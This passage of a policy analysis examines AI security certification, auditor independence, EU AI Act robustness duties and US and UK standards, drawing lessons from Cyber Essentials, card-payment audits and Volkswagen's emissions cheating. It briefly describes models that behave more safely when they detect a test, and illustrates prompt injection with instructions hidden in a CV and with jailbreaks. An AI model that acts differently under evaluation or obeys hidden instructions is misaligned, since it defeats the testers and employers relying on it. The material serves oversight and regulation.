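Pye Tait Consulting's surveys can't remove these doubts. The firm compared 606 current and former certificate holders with 516 organisations that had never been certified, but did not match the two groups in detail. Many certificate holders received the survey from the companies that had assessed them. Among the uncertified organisations approached by telephone, only about 6% took part. Holders also thought it very likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, with average ratings between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. The evaluators reasonably warn that these ratings may reflect overconfidence,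 but they could also be accurate.

The evidence for the controls is better than the evidence for the certificate. In a study of 20 small and medium-sized firms that the evaluation cites, the controls fully dealt with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly with another 29%. For security measures more generally, *A meta-review of security control effectiveness* (2024) found that exposing fewer systems to attackers and installing updates quickly were consistently the two most effective. A firm can do both without a certificate, though an annual assessment may stop it from neglecting them.

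Separating the two effects would require a fairer comparison. The government could offer free certification to a random half of the firms that apply for help, then compare incidents in both halves. It could also study firms that sought the certificate because a customer insisted. There are many such firms, since about 35% of the holders surveyed gave government contracts as their main reason for getting certified. The evaluators considered following firms from before certification until at least a year afterwards, but chose the quicker comparison.

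Certification schemes can attract untrustworthy firms. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. When a seal is easy to get, dishonest sites have more to gain from it than honest ones. An AI certificate that is easy to get could attract dishonest developers for the same reason.

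Even an effective voluntary scheme may reach few firms. The Record reported that Cyber Essentials had certified under 1% of more than five million eligible organisations after almost ten years. About 31% of large firms were certified, so the low overall rate partly reflects the huge number of tiny businesses.

### Certificates that answered the wrong question

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. The vendor writes down what the product should protect and against whom, and a licensed laboratory checks the claim. The scheme has seven assurance levels, and a higher level means that the evaluation was more thorough, not necessarily that the product is more secure.

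Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002. The requirements it met assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual attempts to break in. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in the same operating system. The certificate was accurate, but the evaluation had left out attackers that anyone connecting the computer to the internet needed protection from. An AI certificate that omits the threat model would mislead buyers in the same way.

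Common Criteria certificates apply to a particular version and configuration, so customers may have to choose between the certified version and a newer one that fixes known flaws. The scheme allows lighter checks for minor changes, but someone still has to decide which changes are minor. In 2014, participating countries moved towards shared requirements for each type of product, which gives vendors less freedom to set themselves easy targets.

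Payment-card companies imposed security rules through contracts and required annual assessments of large merchants and processors. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it that November and December. Heartland, a payment processor, passed in April 2008, before the discovery of a breach that exposed about 130 million card numbers.

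Defenders of the rules often reply that investigators found no breached company fully compliant at the time. This is weak evidence because investigators search a breached company for faults until they understand what went wrong, while a similar company that escapes attack gets no such scrutiny. The rules may still have prevented many other thefts, and two famous failures can't disprove that.

Compliance fades between assessments. Verizon, which sells assessments, reported that 27.9% of the organisations it checked were fully compliant at their interim assessment in 2019, down from 55.4% in 2016. The figures cover only Verizon's clients, and missing a single requirement counts as failure, but these companies knew the rules and had good reason to prepare.

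### How Volkswagen passed

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. It turned the pollution controls fully on in the laboratory and reduced them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

In 2013, independent researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by attaching portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit, which showed that it was achievable on the road. The gap was so large that a sample of three cars was enough to reveal it. Europe later added road tests to its approval procedure.

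An AI developer could cheat in much the same way by applying stricter filters to a known tester's account than to other customers' accounts. A model may also behave more safely when it detects a test, even if the developer didn't plan this. A laboratory should therefore repeat part of its test through accounts the developer can't identify, then compare the results.

### When the client pays the auditor

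Auditors who depend on the companies they judge have a reason to be lenient. A developer can look for a lenient laboratory, and a laboratory that gives a strict verdict may lose the next contract. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) showed that they could tap card details and PINs from two widely used payment terminals with cheap equipment, although both terminals had passed security evaluations. They partly blamed these incentives for the failure.

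The best test of a remedy is a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, reported by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random subset, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

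These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and their plants reduced pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. But because the assignment was random, careful plants choosing honest auditors can't explain the result.

Most of this could work for AI. Developers could pay into a fund that assigns laboratories, and a second laboratory could repeat a sample of the attacks. Paying laboratories for accuracy would be harder, because a pollution reading has a correct value, while two skilled, honest red teams may find different jailbreaks. The fund could instead reward a laboratory for finding weaknesses that other laboratories confirm.

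Under the AI Act, providers of biometric systems generally choose their own notified body. Annex VII requires them to declare that they have not lodged the same application with another one. This prevents a provider from trying several bodies at once, but it can still apply first to the one with a reputation for being the most lenient.

Strict independence rules also reduce the supply of assessors, since many people who know how to attack AI models work for developers or sell them advice. A rule against assessors certifying work they advised on seems essential, but a ban on anyone who has recently worked for an AI company might leave almost nobody to do the assessments.

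The shortage is already a concern in Europe. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, expects bottlenecks because authorities must designate these bodies before they can assess AI medical devices. Its members would benefit from simpler rules, but the timetable supports its prediction. Bodies already approved under product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, just over six months before the duties for such products begin. The 2026 amendment lets them use a single application where product law provides for one. It also classifies bodies by product and by AI technology, so expertise in X-ray machines alone will not qualify a body to assess the AI software that analyses the images.

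About 900 assessors could handle some 41,000 Cyber Essentials certificates a year, or about 46 each, because most assessments are short and follow a fixed list. Testing an AI model by attacking it takes much longer. If 500 products each needed three skilled testers for a month, twice a year, the work would require 250 full-time testers. Automated attacks could reduce that number considerably, and human testers could concentrate on the products that could do the most harm.

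### Which lessons apply to AI

Before creating Cyber Essentials, its designers studied real attacks and found that a few known controls would have stopped them. No comparable set of controls reliably stops prompt injection. A basic AI certificate could still cover limited permissions, logs that someone reads, verified files and promptly installed updates, all of which an assessor can check in a day or two. The issuer would have to state clearly that the certificate does not measure resistance to a skilled attacker.

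Insurance claims will also be a poor guide for some time. Thousands of small firms suffer ordinary cyberattacks every year, but confirmed thefts of a leading model's weights are too rare for a useful comparison between certified developers and others. Most of the evidence on weight security will have to come from inspections and simulated break-ins.

AI models are easier to check than cars or retailers' networks in one respect, because a laboratory can run thousands of attacks overnight on an exact copy of a model and repeat them after every update. Payment-card assessors could not rebuild a retailer's network every week to test whether it was still secure.

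The West Virginia researchers who tested Volkswagen's diesel cars didn't need the company's permission. An AI developer, however, can close the account of anyone who attacks its model, and its terms of use often forbid such testing. A certification scheme should therefore require developers to let approved researchers test models through ordinary accounts, without telling the developer first, and publish their findings once the developer has had time to fix the problems.

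## How does European law turn these standards into duties?

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring and CV sorting as examples of such systems. The Act states the duty in a few general sentences and leaves the technical detail to standards.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. A company that breaks this rule can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

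Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its environment. The provider may use backup or fail-safe plans, such as passing images from an unfamiliar machine to a radiologist. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also limit the risk that the system's biased outputs distort what it learns next. For example, a recruitment assistant that learned only from the people it shortlisted would get no data on whether it had wrongly rejected others.

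Paragraph 5 covers attacks. Systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", according to the official wording reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*. It is not obvious who counts as unauthorised. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV has permission to send the CV, and a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot has a valid account. Nolte and colleagues think jailbreaks fit best under cybersecurity, which works if "unauthorised" describes what the person does to the system rather than whether they may use it.

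The Act seems to set a higher standard for accidents than for attacks, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest the reason is that providers have more control over accidents. Taken literally, though, "as resilient as possible" would favour a scan-reading system that sent every slightly unusual image to a radiologist. Other articles of the Act soften the phrase by requiring providers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance the requirements against each other, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

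### How citation shifts the burden of proof

Under Article 40, the law presumes that a product complies if it follows a standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission, public authorities must then prove that the product does not comply.

Suppose hidden instructions succeed against the recruitment assistant 2% of the time. Without a cited standard, the company has to persuade the national authority that a 2% success rate reflects an appropriate level of security. If the company has followed a cited cybersecurity standard, the authority has to show that the assistant is still not secure enough.

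This *presumption of conformity* covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act, so a buyer can check which requirements a company's claim of compliance covers. Authorities can order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

The presumption could make weak limits hard to challenge if a standard lets providers choose their own, as the cybersecurity draft probably does. A provider could decide that a 5% attack success rate was acceptable, document its reasons, pass its own test, and gain a legal presumption that 5% is "appropriate". The authority would then have to prove that 5% was too high, with no official figure to compare it with.

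The Commission could prevent this by citing the AI cybersecurity standard with a restriction on limits that providers set for themselves. It did something similar in January 2025, when it cited three cybersecurity standards for radio equipment but withheld the presumption of conformity from products that let users go without a password, even though the standards allowed this.

### Which standards have legal effect now

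The Commission has cited one standard under the AI Act, and it covers neither robustness nor security.

| Subject | State of the work | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286, published July 2026 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282, planned for January 2027 | No |
| Accuracy | Restarted August 2026 | No |
| Robustness | Restarted August 2026 | No |

Digital Policy Alert reports that Implementing Decision 2026/2274, published in the Official Journal on 14 October, cited EN 18286. The Commission announced it five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, says the other standards were still under development.

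EN 18286 took about three months to go from publication to citation. At that pace, a cybersecurity standard published in January could have legal effect by spring 2027. The rules for all European standards may change in the meantime. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the current one.

Article 15 applies even if no standard is ready when the duties begin. The provider must then explain in its technical documentation which changes and attacks it tested and why the results are good enough. It can use ETSI's security standard or ISO/IEC's test methods as evidence, but neither gives it the presumption of conformity.

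If the Commission filled the gap with its own common specifications, they would be harder to depart from than a standard, because a company that did so would have to show that its method was at least as good.

### When the duties begin

The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay partly on missing standards. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late.

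The robustness standard may well not be ready by the first date, because the committee restarted work only 16 months before then and its first standard under the Act took three years.

Many products will also be exempt after the duties begin. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the exemption has no end date for systems sold to private buyers.

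A vendor could therefore release a scan-reading program in July 2028 and sell it to private clinics for years under medical-device law alone. If the vendor then found that the program missed cancers in scans from Philips machines, retraining it might count as a significant change and make all the AI Act's duties apply. The exemption thus gives the vendor a reason not to fix the fault. Parliament and the Council could have avoided this by ending the exemption for everyone on a set date.

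Article 15 may not apply in full even to new AI systems in products. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements there. Machinery has left the main high-risk regime and will get matching requirements under its own law. The Commission must also request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together, which should reduce duplicate testing.

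### Do the new drafts fix the Act's wording?

Nolte and colleagues identified several problems with Article 15 in 2025, before most of the current drafts existed.

The first problem is that the AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness and attacks as a matter of cybersecurity, while the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 uses "cybersecurity" for both. The difference matters because the AI Act accepts certificates issued under the 2019 law as evidence of compliance, as far as they cover the AI Act's requirements.

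The standards committee plans separate standards for robustness and security, following the AI Act's division. This helps companies know which standard to consult, but one fault can still fall under both. For example, faint noise that hides a tumour in a scan may come from a worn-out detector or an attacker, and the clinic may be unable to tell which. The committee should make sure that the two standards don't set conflicting limits for the same kind of image.

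The second problem is that Article 15 regulates systems, while researchers mostly test models. Nolte and colleagues interpret the Act as requiring providers to assess each component and combine the results. The cybersecurity draft partly addresses this by starting from the conditions in which the whole system will run. ISO/IEC's published robustness methods still cover only neural networks.

Component tests show where a weakness lies, but the provider has to attack the complete assistant to find out how often attacks succeed. Suppose a filter misses 10% of hidden instructions, and the model, tested without the filter, obeys 20% of them. If the two weaknesses are unrelated, 2% of attacks will succeed against the complete assistant. But if the model obeys every instruction that the filter misses, 10% will succeed.

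Nolte and colleagues also propose a test for the "AI-specific vulnerabilities" for which the Act requires special measures. They would call a vulnerability AI-specific if replacing the AI model with ordinary hand-written rules would remove it. A hidden sentence telling the recruitment assistant to rank an applicant first would exploit such a vulnerability, because a program that only counted keywords would ignore the sentence. Stuffing a CV with invisible keywords would not count, since it could fool the simpler program too. The test is helpful because the cybersecurity draft leaves conventional security to other standards, although a provider still has to deal with both tricks.

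The third problem is that the Act never defines "consistent" performance. Researchers often measure consistency by variance, or how far results stray from their average. Low variance alone would be a poor target, because it would rank a program that caught 70% of cancers every month above one that improved from 85% to 95%. Here too, a standard needs to set a minimum level as well as a limit on how far performance can fall.

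So far, the standards provide procedures for detecting a decline but do not define when a decline is unacceptable. The cybersecurity draft lists events that trigger a new test, and the Commission asked for the quality-management standard to include monitoring after sale. A numerical limit, or at least a method for setting one, would naturally belong in the accuracy and robustness standards, but work on both has only just restarted.

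### A jailbreak rule that already applies

One European rule on resistance to misuse took effect on 2 December 2026 without any standard to support it. It bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems whose providers never intended this use, if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

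The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them, so the provider of an image generator has to consider jailbreaks. According to the European Parliament and Council, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. This test does not cover attacks that require significant technical modification of the system, which probably excludes many cases where someone retrains a downloaded model.

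The rule applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and breaches of the Act's bans carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. But it has the same gap as Article 15, because nobody has said how unlikely is "sufficiently" unlikely. If a jailbreak works once in 50 attempts, a determined user can reproduce the result in an afternoon. A shared test would help providers and regulators, and it is more urgent here than for the high-risk duties because companies can already be fined.

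### Where the Cyber Resilience Act overlaps

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, such as routers, smart locks and browsers. As adopted, it applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for recruitment tools begin.

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. This spares companies from proving the same thing twice. The Digital Omnibus added the rule to the AI Act itself so that companies would notice it.

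The condition about the declaration matters because a company could install updates promptly, encrypt its data and fix reported bugs, yet sell an assistant that follows any instruction hidden in a CV. The company should not be able to claim compliance with Article 15 on the basis of those conventional measures alone. The shortcut also does not cover the accuracy and robustness requirements, so the manufacturer still has to show that its product copes with ordinary changes.

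Some AI systems fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Medical devices have their own rules, so an AI system that reads medical scans can't use the shortcut. A recruitment assistant that customers install is covered, but one they use only through a website probably isn't, unless it supports the functions of another product.

Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also arriving late. The first came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first standard sets general principles for managing security from design until the manufacturer withdraws the product. More detailed standards will follow for particular kinds of product.

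### What the law asks of the largest models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the Commission can designate models below that threshold.

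Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act's introductory text mentions accidental leaks, theft, unauthorised releases and ways around safety measures, so it covers stolen weights as well as jailbreaks.

"Adequate" is unlikely to be intended as a lower standard than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. Nolte and colleagues consider a lower standard possible, but point out that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use a single word for both terms. All the language versions have equal legal force.

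The difference is clearer on robustness. Article 55 does not require developers to keep a model working when conditions change by accident. If a language model gives worse answers to people who make spelling mistakes, its developer has not broken this article. But a company that builds a recruitment assistant on the model must meet Article 15's robustness requirement, even though it can't retrain the model or see its training data.

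To help that company, the Act requires a written agreement with the model's supplier on information, technical access and other assistance. Since the 2026 amendment, breaking this rule can lead to a fine. That gives a small company some leverage against a large developer, but the company may still have to accept the developer's standard contract.

### The Code of Practice

No European standard exists for general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, according to the European Parliament. Developers can instead follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

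Under the Code's security section, each developer sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, a standard close to RAND's SL3. The developer must also consider other attackers it expects, given what its models can do, so it decides for itself whether to prepare for foreign intelligence agencies.

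The main controls resemble those in RAND's lists. Developers keep a register of the devices that store weights, encrypt the weight files, restrict the interfaces that can reach them, screen staff who have access, and bring in outside security reviewers. A developer can use different measures if they achieve the same aims.

The Code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible in principle, but a model may be worse than another at mathematics and better at hacking, so the comparison should be based on dangerous abilities rather than average benchmark scores.

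The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that do not sign must still obey Article 55, but have to find another way to show that they do.

Signing the Code gives developers weaker legal protection than following a cited standard. They can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but it creates no presumption of conformity. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the Code and extend its validity across the EU.

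Even signatories may struggle to know what the Code requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal study of just one commitment, on who inside a company manages systemic risks. The Code divides that work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study adds a detailed checklist, which should make the commitment easier to audit. A similar checklist for the Security Goal would probably do more to prevent theft.

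### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The percentage gives the higher limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

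The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests followed a series of security incidents at leading AI developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not say which companies received them.

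On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said developers should get their models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone yet.

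A recall would do little about stolen weights or a model that people have already downloaded. For those risks, the Office's power to ask about security beforehand is more useful than its power to punish a developer afterwards. The Office could also use the answers to its first requests to decide what "adequate" protection means, and publish its general conclusions so that other developers know what to expect, without revealing anyone's defences.

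## How do the United States, the United Kingdom and China use such standards?

The United States, the United Kingdom and China have security standards for AI, but none uses the EU's presumption of conformity. American standards are voluntary until a customer or a law requires them. The United Kingdom turned a voluntary national code into a European standard. China's main standard is also formally voluntary, but a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to convince officials that it meets the standard's pass marks.

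### NIST and its testing centre

NIST develops measurements and writes guidance, but it cannot give companies orders and leaves enforcement to others. CAISI, its AI centre, tests models that developers provide voluntarily and drafts guidance on preventing misuse. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The centre may be losing its independence. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to the national cyber director and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a recent request that the centre's staff report informally to a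 White House office. The same Associated Press story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

A White House official cited coordination problems, which is plausible because several agencies now help test models. But testers who answer to political appointees may find it harder to criticise a company the president likes, or to clear one he dislikes. If they also publish nothing, outsiders can't tell whether political pressure has affected their findings.

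NIST still runs its own tests. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Keeping the data secret should make the scores more reliable than those from a public benchmark.

### A classified benchmark

NIST does not control the most important federal test of leading models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must consult several officials, including NIST's director.

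Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This section of the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so a developer can decline to take part and release the model anyway.

The White House finished the voluntary framework on 3 August, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or the starting date. The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. However, the administration later declined to produce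 key documents, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information).

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu criticises the arrangement because the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

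The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a set of difficult hacking tasks could help attackers. This doesn't justify hiding the whole framework, since the government could publish the kinds of ability it tests and how it reaches a decision without revealing the tasks. Liu's research centres would be independent of the developers, who don't fund them, but less independent of the agencies, with which they already have working relationships. Liu counts these relationships as an advantage.

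The benchmark also differs from a robustness or security standard because it measures what a model could do to other people's computers, not how well the model itself resists attack. A model could score low, and so avoid further attention, even if it followed every instruction hidden in an email.

### What a control overlay adds

NIST's most detailed work on securing AI systems starts from Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls on which the SL5 standard also builds. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in the blanks that the catalogue leaves to each organisation. NIST plans overlays for five uses:

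- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as software that assesses credit applications
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI models

The clearest example is control RA-05, on scanning for vulnerabilities. Normally, each organisation decides how often to scan. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which specifies scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment. NIST also advises organisations to scan machine-learning libraries and model files, which a scanner set up for office computers could miss.

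If the company selling the recruitment assistant followed this overlay, April's fine-tuning would trigger a new scan. But scanners mostly detect known software flaws, so a scan could find an outdated library and still miss that the model had become more likely to follow hidden instructions.

The overlay also includes SC-07(10), the control that the SL5 standard uses to limit how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. NIST instead applies it to information that leaks through ordinary use of the model, and suggests testing whether an attacker could plant data that later makes the model reveal more of its training data. Two companies could therefore both truthfully claim to have implemented SC-07(10) yet be protected against different attacks.

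The outline works through 11 controls as examples and lists 48 more as candidates. Six of the 11 go beyond the "moderate" set of controls that NIST assumes an organisation already has. The outline adds explanation to all 11, but it fills in a blank only in RA-05 and doesn't change the wording of any requirement. NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model until it meets limits on quality metrics that they have set themselves. Like the European drafts, the overlay therefore doesn't specify what those limits should be.

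NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as websites check for malicious database commands. This will not work well for language models. Such checks can catch commands with a fixed grammar, but an instruction in a CV to rank the applicant highly looks like any other prose. The overlays for generative AI and agents will need a different defence.

NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026. On 20 October, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only a concept paper and the outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

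NIST did change the project's name that day, from COSAiS to COSIS. On 29 September the president had signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as "ushering in super intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI", but "SI" is already the code in NIST's catalogue for a family of controls on system and information integrity. Older documents keep the old term, so anyone looking for American guidance now has to search under both names. EU law and the ISO/IEC standards also keep the old term.

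### What the September accord promises

The president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for the most advanced models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems or gain access in unintended ways.
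2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

For testing, the outside check is the useful part. But the four layers do not specify any test, pass mark, attacker or level of protection for model weights. A company could have all four and still leave its weights within reach of an ordinary criminal gang, because the auditor would confirm only that the controls work as the company intended. The layers also do not address who chooses and pays the auditor, although the Gujarat experiment suggests that this matters a great deal.

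The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so more specific rules may follow. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation in response to a run of safety failures.

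The promises may still have some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. A signatory that advertised independent audits but never held any would risk such action, though one that held weak audits would probably be safe.

### Where voluntary texts gain force

The United States uses such standards mainly through federal purchasing. Agencies must apply NIST's security controls to their own computer systems, and companies that sell them cloud services must meet a version of the same controls under a programme called FedRAMP. An agency could add the AI overlays to a contract without new legislation. The overlays would still be optional for everyone else, and NIST expects each organisation to adapt them as needed.

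Congress went further for the military in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Department of Defense to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as model tampering, prompt injection, extraction and jailbreaks. Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for the department. The framework must address insider threats, supply chains, tampering and theft, build on existing NIST publications and eventually become part of the contract rules.

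The act could affect many products besides military ones, because a developer that trains one model for all its customers can't easily protect the weights better for the Pentagon than for everyone else. But the act sets no maximum attack success rate or RAND security level, so its effect depends on what the department writes into the contracts.

California and New York rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it uses national and international standards and protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

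SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company choose them. A developer that promises RAND's SL4 but reaches only SL3 may face a fine, while one that promises SL2 and reaches it faces none. Lawyers will probably advise companies to promise less. The reporting rule also has a gap, because theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company need not report any other theft of weights to the state under that heading.

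New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to resemble California's law, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Fines under the RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Three proposals in Congress would go beyond disclosure, although none was law in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison that month in the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

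| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations and blocking powers, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

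The MONITOR Act would need technical standards most, because officials can't approve or reject a model consistently without agreed tests. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside a company could inspect networks and question staff, as they would need to do to check the security of model weights. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and three or four generations of models might appear in that time.

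### How Britain exported its code

Britain has less market power than the United States, China or the EU, so companies have less reason to design products around a purely British rule. The UK government tried to get its rule into a standard that other countries would use. Its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) announced that the government would submit the code and an implementation guide to ETSI.

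Britain's work began with guidelines that its National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed. The government consulted on a draft code between May and August 2024. Of those who replied, 80% supported the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Because respondents chose to take part, these figures don't show what industry as a whole thought. The government published the final code on 31 January 2025, and ETSI adopted EN 304 223 that December.

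Much of the British code's wording survived, including its 13 principles. Its weaknesses survived too, such as the vague duty to withstand attacks and the recommendation, rather than requirement, to record the web addresses of training data.

ETSI suited this plan because it isn't an EU institution, and Britain kept its place there after leaving the EU. A country that brings a complete draft and a guide also has a large advantage, since other members are more likely to edit a text than to write a rival one. But Britain's influence is limited, because following the British-inspired text gives a company no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

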